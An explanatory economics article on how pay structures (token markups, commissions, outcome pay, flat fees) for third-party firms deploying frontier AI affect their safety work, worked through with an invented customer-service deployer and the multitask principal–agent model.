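# How pay structures shape safety and volume at third-party firms deploying frontier AI

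## Who deploys frontier AI for the laboratories, and what safety work falls to them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. The laboratories that develop these models sell a large part of their output through other firms, such as cloud companies that resell access, consultancies that fit a model into a bank's back office, and software houses that build products on it. A deployer here is any firm that did not develop the model but puts it to work for customers. Deployers do much of the work that keeps a model from causing harm once it is in use. They test and monitor it, review what it does, report incidents and sometimes refuse jobs. Their income usually depends on other things, such as how heavily clients use the model or how many jobs it finishes, and economists have long suspected that such pay draws effort away from work it doesn't reward.

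Take an invented deployer, Pellworth. It has forty employees and runs a customer-service assistant for a chain of shops selling furniture and household appliances. The assistant answers questions about deliveries, returns and warranties, can issue refunds of up to $200, and handles about 100,000 conversations a month. Pellworth rents the underlying model through a cloud company, at roughly ten cents a conversation. Two employees read samples of the conversations and take over the ones that go wrong. (The trade would call this software an AI agent. Economists have an older claim on the word "agent", for a party that does work on another's behalf, so Pellworth's software is "the assistant" and Pellworth itself will turn out to be the agent.)

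### From the laboratory to the public

The retailer pays Pellworth, Pellworth pays the cloud company, and the cloud company keeps a fee and passes the rest to the laboratory. The shopper who types a question does not pay any of them for the answer.

Sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft brought in 48% of revenue at Anthropic, the laboratory behind the Claude models, in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's fees to channel partners, a group that includes the three cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* draws these figures from the filing Anthropic made before its stock-market listing. The increase in fees equals about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue for the same six months, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts at $16.3 billion.

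Harm falls mostly on those at the bottom of the chain. Suppose the assistant tells a shopper that a recalled gas heater is safe to use, and she gets hurt. The retailer may face a claim and lose customers. Pellworth may lose the contract, but it will owe damages only if a court or its contract makes it pay. The cloud company and the laboratory are further removed and have little to fear beyond bad press. If a thief instead steals Pellworth's access key and uses the model to write attack software, the victims have no dealings with any firm in the chain.

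Clients do exert some pressure for safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that business and government buyers tend to be more averse to risk than consumers, while consumer markets may suffer from poor information and from risks that fall on outsiders. Pellworth's buyer is a retailer, which will care about losses that come back to it, but the people talking to the assistant are consumers, and the retailer has much less reason to spend money on preventing harms that don't cost it anything.

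### The kinds of deployer

Cloud resellers are the deployers closest to the laboratories. Amazon (through its Bedrock service), Google and Microsoft sell access to models that their customers build into applications. The resellers' own safety work is mostly checking traffic for abuse.

Consultancies and systems integrators work inside the client's organization, connecting a model to its data and procedures. CRN's *Anthropic Takes Step Toward IPO Amid Channel Development* names Infosys, Accenture, Cognizant, Slalom and Leidos among Anthropic's partners, along with newer firms built around AI, such as Tribe AI. IBM has a similar alliance with OpenAI, under which its consulting arm takes in OpenAI's models and engineers trained by OpenAI (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

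Software vendors, such as Pellworth, build and sell products that run on someone else's model. Laboratories have also set up deployment companies with outside investors. One is the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls and in which investment firms and several consultancies have put money (OpenAI, 2026). These groups can overlap. A consultancy can sell its own software, and a cloud company can own part of the laboratory whose model it resells.

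Outside testers have much the same problem. A laboratory may hire a firm to attack a model before release, or to measure how far it could help with a cyberattack, and the firm runs the frontier model for a fee. Safety work is the service these firms sell, so their contracts cover it. But a tester paid per completed evaluation earns as much for a careless one as for a thorough one. The tester also depends for next year's contract on the company whose model it may rate poorly.

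### The forms of pay

Pellworth could earn its living from the retailer's assistant in several ways.

- Hourly or fixed fee: Pellworth charges $150 an hour, or $60,000 to build the assistant, however many shoppers later use it.
- Markup on tokens: tokens are the small units of text in which laboratories meter use; Pellworth buys $10,000 worth in a month, bills the retailer $13,000 and keeps the difference.
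- Commission on client usage: the retailer buys its tokens directly, and the seller pays Pellworth 10% of whatever the retailer spends.
- Subscription: the retailer pays $30,000 a month, in busy months and quiet ones.
- Outcome pay: the retailer pays 40 cents for each conversation that the assistant settles without a human.
- Equity: Pellworth holds shares in the laboratory and gains when the laboratory's value rises.

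Markups and commissions are volume pay, meaning pay that rises with use. Outcome pay also rises with volume, as long as the share of conversations that the assistant settles holds steady. Under a subscription, an extra conversation brings in nothing and costs Pellworth ten cents in tokens, so the firm has no reason to inflate usage. However, it gains from cutting any cost the retailer will not notice, such as an hour of human review. Hourly billing can pay for safety work if the client agrees that testing and review are billable.

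These forms of pay can be combined. The cloud companies take a fee on each sale of Claude, and Amazon and Google also hold economic stakes in Anthropic, which Bloomberg estimates at roughly 9% and at least 6.6% respectively, according to Hindustan Times. The laboratories also charge their own customers in different ways. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individuals can take a monthly subscription. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise by the seat, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* contrasts with the deployment company's custom systems.

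### The safety work, and the law's version of it

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the duties of deployers of "high-risk" systems. They must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Where they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and representative. They must monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately notify first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and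 must tell people when a system in one of the listed high-risk areas makes or assists decisions about them.

The article lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources for oversight. It does not specify a number of reviewers or hours, so a firm can try to spend as little as possible on the work.

Article 26 would mostly not apply to Pellworth. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the high-risk areas for stand-alone systems, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Answering questions about late sofa deliveries falls under none of these. If the retailer asked the assistant to judge which shoppers may pay by instalments, that would probably be high-risk, because the Act puts scoring people's creditworthiness in that category. The Act also uses "deployer" in its own sense, for a person or body "using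 an AI system under its authority" (quoted in VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). By that definition, the retailer may well be the deployer. Pellworth may well be the "provider", which has separate and heavier duties, if it supplies the assistant under its own name. Article 26 is therefore useful here as a description of the work, but which firm must do that work depends on the facts of each contract.

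The article also does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most of the Act's transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August 2026, including the duty to ensure that people using ordinary chatbots are told they are dealing with a machine.

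At Pellworth the safety tasks look like this, with what each of the two outside parties can observe.

| Task | At Pellworth | What the retailer can see | What the laboratory can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Some hundreds of scripted conversations, hostile ones included, before launch and after every change of model | A test report, if it asks for one; little about how hard the tests were | Traffic that looks much like any other |
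| Monitoring | Watching live conversations for wrong answers, misuse and stolen keys | Whatever Pellworth shares | Automated flags, for some models; seldom what Pellworth did next |
| Human review | Two employees who can overrule the assistant | Names and a rota; not how closely anyone reads | Nothing |
| Keeping logs | Six months of conversations in storage | Yes: it can ask for one from five months ago | At most its own copy, if it keeps one |
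| Incident reporting | Telling the retailer, the laboratory and, where the law requires it, the authorities | Reports that arrive; missing ones only if a shopper complains | Reports that arrive; missing ones hardly ever |
| Suspension | Switching the assistant off when it looks dangerous | That it is off; not the day it should have been | A fall in traffic, with no cause attached |
| Turning away a risky use | Declining the instalment job | Yes, since it made the request | Nothing: the sale never appears |
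| Telling shoppers it is a machine | A notice in the chat window | Yes, by opening the chat | Yes, by opening the chat |

Notices and stored logs are easy to check, but tasks that need judgement and attention are hard to check even when they are documented. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns companies preparing for Article 26 that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. This documentation would let the retailer catch Pellworth if it did no review at all, but would be less useful for detecting reviewers who skim.

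Laboratories' access to customer data on Bedrock has changed within a single year. Prompts and outputs used to stay inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, had to let Anthropic hold their data for 30 days, with human review. Anthropic set 30 days as the default minimum for these models on every platform. Most OpenAI models on Bedrock have a lighter rule. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, only traffic that an automated classifier flags may be stored, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for no retention.

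Anthropic's reason was that serious misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, and that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. Banks and other regulated firms accepted this reasoning but still could not buy on those terms, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). The compromise leaves the data in the customer's own cloud storage, where software scans it and sends warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee reviews the material, so the customer needs staff to review the alerts. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, written when an early version came out in November 2026, reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data behind it, and that the customer decides how to respond.

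If Pellworth held its account on those terms, the laboratory would know that an alarm had gone off but could not directly tell whether anyone had responded. Pellworth would pay the salary of the person responding, who would bring in no revenue. There are good reasons for the design, since banks are right to worry about who reads their files, but it moves a safety task from the company that built the model to a firm whose pay may be unrelated to that task.

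### Principal, agent and hidden effort

Economists call the party that pays for work the principal and the party that does it the agent, and they study cases where the principal cannot fully watch the agent. The retailer is Pellworth's principal. The laboratory becomes a second principal if it pays a commission, and even if it pays nothing, it relies on Pellworth for work it cannot see.

Hidden effort is the part of the work that the principal cannot observe, such as how carefully a reviewer reads. Because serious incidents are rare, a retailer learns very little from a year without one about whether the firm it hired is careful. Suppose a careless Pellworth would have a serious incident in one month out of fifty, and a careful Pellworth in one out of two hundred. The careless firm would get through a year without an incident about 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the careful one.

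So the principal pays on something it can count, the performance measure, which may follow the wanted result only loosely. The retailer wants shoppers to get correct answers and safe advice, but it counts conversations that the assistant settled without a human. That count includes the shopper who gave up and the one who was reassured about her gas heater, whether or not the heater was safe.

Pellworth may still do the unseen work properly, because its employees may care about it and a scandal could put a firm of forty people out of business. But the way the firm is paid does not encourage that work and can discourage it. Under outcome pay, a reviewer who intervenes in a doubtful conversation costs the firm 40 cents in lost fees, in addition to her time. The multitask model, economists' standard account of how an agent divides effort between work that others can measure and work they cannot,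 starts from conflicts like this.

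## Why pay for volume can crowd out safety work: the multitask model

The multitask model began as an attempt to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. The older theory assumed that an agent had one task, and implied that the better the principal could measure it, the more closely pay should follow the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, looked for the explanation in the parts of the job that employers don't measure. One of their examples was test-based pay for schoolteachers. Critics argued that if teachers earned more for higher scores in basic skills, they would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests mostly miss. The critics preferred a flat salary, and the model shows when they would be right.

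A deployer's job has the same structure, with settled conversations corresponding to test scores and careful review to creative thinking.

### The parts of the model

The agent decides how much effort to put into each task, and each further unit of effort costs it more than the last. The principal sees only the performance measure, which in the model equals effort plus noise. At Pellworth, the monthly count of settled conversations depends on how hard the firm works, but also on the season, the weather and how many of the retailer's lorries run late.

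Pay consists of a fixed fee plus a constant rate, β, for each unit of the measure. Under Pellworth's outcome pay, the rate is 40 cents for each conversation the assistant settles. If the assistant settles 70,000 in an ordinary month, the firm earns $28,000. If it settles only 50,000 in a quiet month, the firm earns $20,000 and has the same wages to pay.

An agent that dislikes such swings is risk averse. In the model, an uncertain income is worth its average minus a risk premium of ½rβ²σ², where r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the rate quadruples the premium. The principal bears this cost, because the agent won't sign unless the fixed fee covers it. Otherwise, the fixed fee only divides the gains between them. So the best contract is the one with the largest total surplus, which is the work's total value to both parties minus the cost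 of effort and the risk premium.

A constant rate avoids a problem with bonuses for reaching a target. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a saleswoman who earns a bonus if she reaches a monthly target. If she has already reached it near the end of the month, or has no hope of reaching it, she does better to hold sales back for the next month. With a constant rate, one more sale earns her the same whenever she makes it. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that, under the model's assumptions about risk and noise, a constant rate is the best scheme when the agent can watch its results build up and adjust its effort.

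Suppose there is only one task, a unit of output is worth p, and the cost of effort v is ½v². The best rate is then p/(1 + rσ²). As the measure becomes more precise, σ² shrinks and the rate approaches p. On this reasoning, a retailer with an exact count of settled conversations should pay Pellworth nearly the full value of each one.

### Two tasks, one of them paid

Now give Pellworth two kinds of work. Volume effort, v, gets more shoppers to use the assistant and gets it to settle more of their questions. The firm might put the chat button on more pages, or extend the assistant from deliveries to warranty claims. Safety effort, s, goes into hostile tests, reading transcripts and following up alarms. The retailer pays β for each unit of v and nothing for s. Pellworth still gets a private benefit, m, from each unit of safety, because its employees take pride in the product and the firm wants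 a good name. The two kinds of effort together cost it

½(v² + s²) + kvs

Pay for volume can crowd out safety work because of the term kvs. The number k, at least 0 and below 1, measures effort substitution, or how much harder each task becomes as work on the other increases. If k is 0, the tasks don't interfere. As k approaches 1, they draw on a single pool of attention, so an hour spent on one is taken from the other. At a firm of forty people, the engineer who knows how to attack the assistant also builds its new features, so k is probably well above 0.

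Pellworth chooses v and s to make βv + ms, minus that cost, as large as possible. The fixed fee and the risk premium don't depend on its effort, so they drop out. It raises each kind of effort until the last unit costs exactly what it brings in, which gives two equations:

β = v + ks

m = s + kv

The equation for m can also be written as s = m − kv, so each unit of volume effort takes k units away from safety. Solving the pair gives

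v = (β − km)/(1 − k²)

s = (m − kβ)/(1 − k²)

A higher β raises v and lowers s. Pellworth cares about safety as much as before, since m has not changed, but the retailer has made it more valuable for Pellworth's staff to spend their time on volume. In practice the decline in safety work might be hard to notice. Holmström thinks that pressure for measurable results in exploration was probably among the causes of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, though he grants that explanations of the spill vary widely. He observes that a slight delay in servicing a backup system can seem to carry very little risk, so people under pressure put the servicing off. At Pellworth the equivalent would be a reviewer who leaves Friday's transcripts until Monday because a new feature has to go live.

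The retailer, knowing all this, chooses the rate. A unit of volume is worth p to it and a unit of safety is worth b. Suppose it raises β slightly. For each unit of increase in the rate, v rises by 1/(1 − k²) and s falls by k/(1 − k²). An extra unit of volume effort adds p − β to the total, because it is worth p to the retailer and costs Pellworth β. A lost unit of safety effort takes b from the total. (Pellworth itself neither gains nor loses by that last unit, since it had already balanced m against the cost.) Meanwhile the risk premium grows by rσ²β. At the best rate the gains and losses cancel:

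(p − β − kb)/(1 − k²) = rσ²β

Rearranged, this becomes

β* = (p − kb)/(1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula for an agent with one measured task and one that can't be measured. It reduces to the formula above when costs take the form used here.

The numerator of the formula is the value of volume minus kb, the value of the safety work that a unit of volume displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further to spare the agent some risk. Measuring volume more accurately affects only the denominator, so even with a perfect count (σ² = 0), the retailer should pay less than volume is worth.

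The private benefit m does not appear in the formula. A conscientious Pellworth does more safety work than a cynical one at any given rate, but raising the rate reduces safety work by the same amount for both, as long as both do some of each kind of work. So even if the retailer knows the firm is conscientious, it can't assume that a high rate is harmless.

### The example in numbers

In this example, volume and safety are worth the same to the retailer (p = b = 1), k is 0.5, m is 0.6, and risk is left out for now (r = 0). The best rate is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The last row of the table shows the result if both parties could see all the work and agree on it.

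| Arrangement | Volume effort v | Safety effort s | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat pay, β = 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Best rate, β = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Full value, β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Full cooperation | 0.27 | 1.47 | 1.31 |

The surplus is v + 1.6s minus the cost of effort, where 1.6 is the combined benefit to the retailer and Pellworth from a unit of safety. If one unit of surplus is worth $10,000 a month, the two firms have about $7,800 a month to divide under flat pay and $6,400 under the full rate.

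Under flat pay, the formula for v gives a negative number. Effort cannot be negative, so v is zero. The assistant still runs and shoppers still use it, but Pellworth makes no extra effort to increase its use, and does as much safety work as its pride and concern for its reputation motivate. Paying for volume at any rate up to 0.3 changes nothing, because the money doesn't make up for pulling people away from safety work they already want to do.

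At the best rate, 0.5, Pellworth puts some effort into volume and cuts its safety effort by about a fifth. The two firms together are slightly better off than under flat pay. At a rate of 1, which would be best here under the one-task theory, volume effort is three and a half times as high as at 0.5, but Pellworth does less than a quarter of the safety work it did for a flat fee. The two firms together are then worse off than under flat pay, as they are whenever the rate is above 0.7.

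Full cooperation calls for the same volume effort as the best rate, 0.27, and for about three times the safety effort. Without risk, the best rate always gets volume right, whatever the numbers, provided the firm does some of each kind of work. All the remaining loss comes from missing safety work. Going from flat pay to the best rate closes only about 5% of the gap between flat pay and full cooperation. A retailer therefore gains very little by picking the right rate, though it can do a lot of damage by picking one that is too high. To get much closer to 1.31, it would have to address safety directly, by paying for some measure of it or by giving the safety work to people whose pay doesn't depend on volume.

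### When flat pay is best

Flat pay does better if safety matters somewhat more than the table assumes. With everything else unchanged, no positive rate does better than flat pay once b reaches 1.4.

Even a little risk has a similar effect. Pellworth puts no effort into volume until the rate passes 0.3, but its income becomes risky as soon as the rate is above zero. The retailer therefore has to pay a sizeable risk premium before it gets any volume effort in return. In the example, flat pay is the better choice once rσ² exceeds about 0.25. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives for an activity, and say the size of that cost depends on the agent's other tasks.

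This use of risk is open to doubt. In theory, pay should follow performance less closely where results are more uncertain, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research has had trouble finding this pattern. Some deployers are also global consultancies, which can absorb a bad month on one contract. But the case against a high rate of pay for volume doesn't depend on risk, since the table leaves risk out and a rate of 1 is still worse than flat pay.

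The sharpest result in the 1991 paper concerns a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured work. Suppose also that the builder cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them (the extreme case of effort substitution), and will work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay. For a fixed fee, he is then willing to divide those hours however the owner likes. But any reward for punctuality, however small, leads him to put all his hours into finishing on time and none into the unmeasured work. So the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

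Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as a reason why penalties for delay are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can write down quality standards and check them. They grant that another reason is plausible, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would cancel the deadline. If their own explanation is right, it suggests that clients could safely pay more for volume on AI work whose quality they can specify and test, such as copying figures from invoices into a ledger, than on open-ended conversation with the public.

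Other employer practices fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that piece rates are rather rare in manufacturing and that firms using them often also monitor quality closely. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives in firms, takes the theory to predict that complex jobs will seldom carry explicit performance pay, because workers in them have many ways to shift effort towards whatever earns money. These patterns are only suggestive, since a firm may avoid performance pay because it has other ways to direct people, even if effort substitution is not a problem.

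Those other ways matter here because a deployer is an outside contractor. An employer can back a flat salary with rules, set hours, supervision, and a ban on working for anyone else. A retailer that hires Pellworth for a flat fee has few of these powers, and nothing stops Pellworth from moving its best engineer to another client that pays by results. Holmström sees employment and contracting as two coherent systems. In the electronics industry, firms that used independent sales representatives paid them entirely by commission and let them sell other makers' products, while employed sales staff earned fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products. Firms were more likely to employ their own staff when performance was hard to evaluate or when work other than selling was important. Safety work at a deployer seems to fit that description rather well, which is an argument for the retailer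 or the laboratory to do some of it in-house.

### A precise measure of the wrong thing

So far the only fault in the retailer's count has been that it leaves out safety. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts generally fail to produce the best result when they base the agent's pay on something other than the principal's actual objective, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. How badly they fail depends on how the measure relates to that objective. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) separates two faults of a performance measure, risk and distortion. Risk comes from noise, and reducing the noise does not reduce distortion.

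Software meters tokens almost perfectly, for example, so they measure usage with very little noise. But a long-winded answer uses extra tokens, and so does an assistant that tries the same failed lookup four times. Pellworth's 30% markup earns it 30 cents on each dollar of wasted tokens.

A calculation based on an example in Holmström's lecture shows how much this can matter. Say Pellworth can raise the count of settled conversations either by answering questions better, which is worth 1 per unit to the retailer, or by making the "speak to a person" button harder to find, which is worth nothing. Both raise the count equally, and the count has no noise. Each kind of effort costs half its square, and neither makes the other more costly. At a pay rate of β, Pellworth does β of each, and the surplus is β − β². The best rate is one half, which yields 0.25, while better answers alone could have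 yielded 0.5. At a rate of 1 the surplus is zero, because the cost of hiding the button cancels the net gain from better answers. If hiding the button also harms shoppers, for instance because the one asking about her gas heater can't reach a human, the best rate is lower still.

Holmström uses the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling existing customers more products, measured their performance daily and kept tightening the goals. Some managers began opening accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it later paid $185 million in penalties and suffered even greater damage to its reputation. The bank could still count new accounts accurately, but a new account no longer showed that a customer wanted one.

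The two faults need different fixes. If the count is accurate but incomplete, the retailer can lower the rate or also base pay on a measure of safety. If Pellworth can inflate the count, the retailer needs a different one, such as the number of conversations after which the shopper didn't call back within a week. That count would be noisier, because shoppers call back for many reasons, but it might well be a better basis for pay.

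### Where the argument fails

Everything above assumes that k is positive. If k is negative, the tasks are complements, and paying for volume increases safety effort. With k at −0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, Pellworth chooses 0.8 of safety effort under flat pay and 1.47 at a rate of 1. The best rate is 1.5, which is more than volume is worth in itself, because safety effort rises with volume.

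Heavy use could have this effect by revealing faults. A wrong answer that comes up once in 50,000 conversations will appear about twice a month at Pellworth's volume, but it might never appear in a trial. The logs and dashboards that a firm builds to handle more traffic also make it easier to spot a stolen key.

However, Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best rate depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's costs, not in the principal's benefits. If the assistant serves more shoppers, careful review becomes more valuable to the retailer, but this doesn't make Pellworth do any more of it. Paying for volume encourages safety work only if volume makes that work easier for the people doing it. More traffic probably makes faults easier to find. It is less likely to help with fixing them or with reading doubtful conversations attentively, where it just adds to the workload. A deployer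 could easily have a negative k for detection and a positive one for review.

Crowding out also weakens if a firm can buy safety with money. Suppose Pellworth can hire a third reviewer at the going wage without distracting anyone else. Then k is close to zero, and safety effort stays at 0.6 whatever the rate, so the retailer has no reason to pay less than the full value of volume. Safety is still far below the 1.6 that full cooperation would call for, but the shortfall comes from Pellworth not being paid for the safety benefits it creates for the retailer, rather than from volume pay. A fast-growing deployer may do more safety work than a struggling one if growth brings in the cash to hire reviewers.

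Money can replace attention more easily in some tasks than in others. Storage for logs is easy to buy. Skilled testers take longer to find, and someone senior has to read their reports and decide whether to delay a launch. That decision requires the scarcest attention in the firm, just when volume is growing.

Outcome pay can also discourage safety work even when attention is plentiful, because Pellworth loses its fee whenever a reviewer steps in. Suppose each unit of safety effort reduces the count by c units. Pellworth's private return on safety then falls from m to m − cβ, and with k at zero, so does its safety effort. If c is 0.2, a rate of 1 lowers safety effort from 0.6 to 0.4. Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this, because the loss comes from their interventions and not from the time they take. Under any form of volume pay, Pellworth also loses pay when it turns away a risky use.

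The argument weakens again if the deployer bears the harm. Suppose Pellworth had to pay for everything that went wrong, so that its return on a unit of safety rose from 0.6 to 1.6. If we ignore risk, a rate of 1 would produce the same efforts as full cooperation, 0.27 and 1.47. High pay for volume would be the right policy, because the firm would have equally strong reasons to take care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. When they wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the chain a royalty of at most 10% of sales, in effect earning a commission of at least 90%. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The restaurants were otherwise very alike, but a franchisee owned the business and would suffer if it deteriorated. Strong sales incentives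 were therefore safe, and even necessary, since an owner with nothing to gain from current sales might spend too much time on upkeep.

A deployer is only partly in the franchisee's position. It owns its reputation and client list and will protect them. But much of the harm from a misused model falls on strangers, and a firm of forty people may not have the money to compensate them even if a court orders it to.

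Reputation may also be a less dependable safeguard than the constant m implies. Holmström notes that the wish to impress can distort effort much as bonuses do, because some achievements are more visible than others. If AI deployers make their names by launching large projects quickly, pride and reputation also encourage volume, and a flat fee won't remove the imbalance.

### What volume pay is good for

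Under flat pay, Pellworth puts no effort into increasing use of the assistant (the zero in the table's flat-pay row). That is a loss for the retailer, the laboratory and shoppers. The retailer bought the assistant to answer late-delivery questions at two in the morning and to spare its staff the dull ones. The laboratory earns money from usage, and shoppers benefit from getting a correct answer in ten seconds. Volume pay gives the deployer a reason to find out what shoppers need and to keep working after the launch, and it keeps the client from paying much for a product nobody uses.

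If volume is valuable enough, a high rate is the right choice even though it crowds out safety work. If p rises from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the best rate becomes 1. Safety effort falls to 0.13, as it did before, but total surplus is 1.11, compared with 0.78 under flat pay. Evidence that volume pay reduces safety work would therefore not be enough to show that volume pay is a mistake. One would also need to know the value of the extra volume, net of the harm from the extra use itself.

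The rate β* is best for everyone only if the retailer includes in b all the harm that safety work prevents. Suppose it counts only 40% of that harm, because the rest falls on shoppers who never complain or on people outside the chain. It then sets b at 0.4 and pays a rate of 0.8. With everyone's losses counted, the surplus at that rate is about 0.75, which is lower than under flat pay. A commission from the laboratory can have the same effect, because Pellworth responds to its total pay per unit of volume. If the retailer pays the right rate, 0.5, and the laboratory adds 0.3, Pellworth again faces a rate of 0.8.

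Competition for good agents can also push rates up. *Bonus Culture* (Benabou and Tirole, 2016) models employers who bid for talented workers who each have several tasks. The bidding raises performance pay, which draws effort away from long-term investment, cooperation and risk management. The resulting loss can be greater than under a single employer, who would keep incentives too weak in order to keep more of the profit. The model concerns employees, but laboratories and clients competing for a few capable deployers may face similar pressure. Each could see that the going rate was too high and still be unable to offer less.

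## Models of pay and safety between AI suppliers and the firms they serve

The basic multitask model has one client, one agent and no competitors. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have written models closer to the AI industry, with a laboratory that supplies the AI, rival firms that build on it, and people who check its output. In one of these models, a firm that sells more also takes more care. This would suggest that volume pay can support safety if deployers faced the costs the model assigns to them.

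### Safety as a purchase

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider that rents its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. A chatbot saves staff time at an agency, but it may also give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, in which case the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine.

The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, meaning examples used to train the model not to behave harmfully. It then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm next decides how much safety data to add for its own version of the model, and then how much to produce, knowing that prices fall as total output rises. The provider's data helps every firm at once, but it suits each firm's work less well than data the firm collects itself.

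Accidents rise in proportion to the tokens a firm uses, which rise in proportion to its sales. Safety data makes accidents rarer, though each additional example reduces accidents by less than the one before. The firm pays for all of its accidents, but the provider still gains from safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a model that causes them fewer losses.

Each firm tries to keep the sum of its accident losses and its spending on data as small as possible. It therefore invests until the data behind its model reaches

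k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Several of these letters had other meanings in the multitask model. In particular, β is no longer a pay rate.

- k_m is the amount of safety data, counted in examples, that the firm wants.
- b is the part of its accident costs, per unit of output, that more data can reduce.
- β measures how fast accidents fall as data accumulates. If β is 1, twice as much data halves them. If it is 0.5, halving them takes four times as much.
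- A is the profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. It grows in proportion to the size of the market.
- λ is the price of one more example.

If the provider's data already covers part of k_m, the firm buys only the rest.

When β = 1 and the provider adds almost nothing, k_m grows with the square root of A. If Pellworth were such a firm, it might handle 100,000 conversations a month, train its assistant on 10,000 safety examples, and have 40 accidents a month. If its market then grew fourfold, A would quadruple and k_m would double, so Pellworth would train on 20,000 examples. The accident rate would fall from 4 to 2 per 10,000 conversations, but with 400,000 conversations a month, Pellworth would have 80 accidents. It would spend twice as much on safety as before, but half as much per conversation.

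For any positive β, accidents per unit fall as the market grows, but total accidents still rise. The number of accidents that would happen even with perfect training grows with sales.

Tsoy does not model commissions, but a commission on each unit sold would work like a lower cost per unit. If it raised every firm's sales by 21% and β stayed at 1, A would also rise by 21% and each firm's safety data by 10%. Accidents per unit (here, per conversation) would fall by about 9%, but total accidents would rise by 10% because firms would sell more.

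In the previous section's two-task example, volume pay made each conversation less safe. The results differ because Tsoy's firms buy safety at a constant price, however busy they are, so selling more doesn't divert attention from safety. They also pay for each accident, so every extra customer adds to the accident costs that safety data can reduce. Under those conditions, there is no reason in the multitask model to avoid volume pay either.

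A deployer that bears only some of the cost of harm buys less safety. If Pellworth paid 40% of the cost of its accidents, b would fall to 40% of its former value. With β = 1, it would buy 37% less safety data, and its accidents per conversation would rise by 58%. If it paid none of the cost, it would buy no safety data.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, whose frequency falls smoothly as training data accumulates. The model gives no reason to expect that a growing deployer would guard well against a thief who uses a stolen key to write attack software. The paper is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that the firms are alike and that the AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business.

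### Competition and the form of the fee

A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because they have only moved between its members. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, β at 1, and products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, their safety data is about 53% above that level.

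This isn't necessarily too much for the public. In the same example, the firms invest about 3% less than would be best for them and their customers combined, and that comparison leaves out any direct harm to customers from accidents.

More competition can reduce safety. It gives each firm a reason to be safer than its rivals, but it also leaves each firm with less profit to protect. Going from two firms to five therefore lowers the amount of safety data behind each firm's model by about 17%.

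The provider is more likely to invest too little, because it pays for its safety data before it negotiates fees with the firms and then gets only part of what the data is worth to them. Together, the firms would pay for more data, but each negotiates only its own fee.

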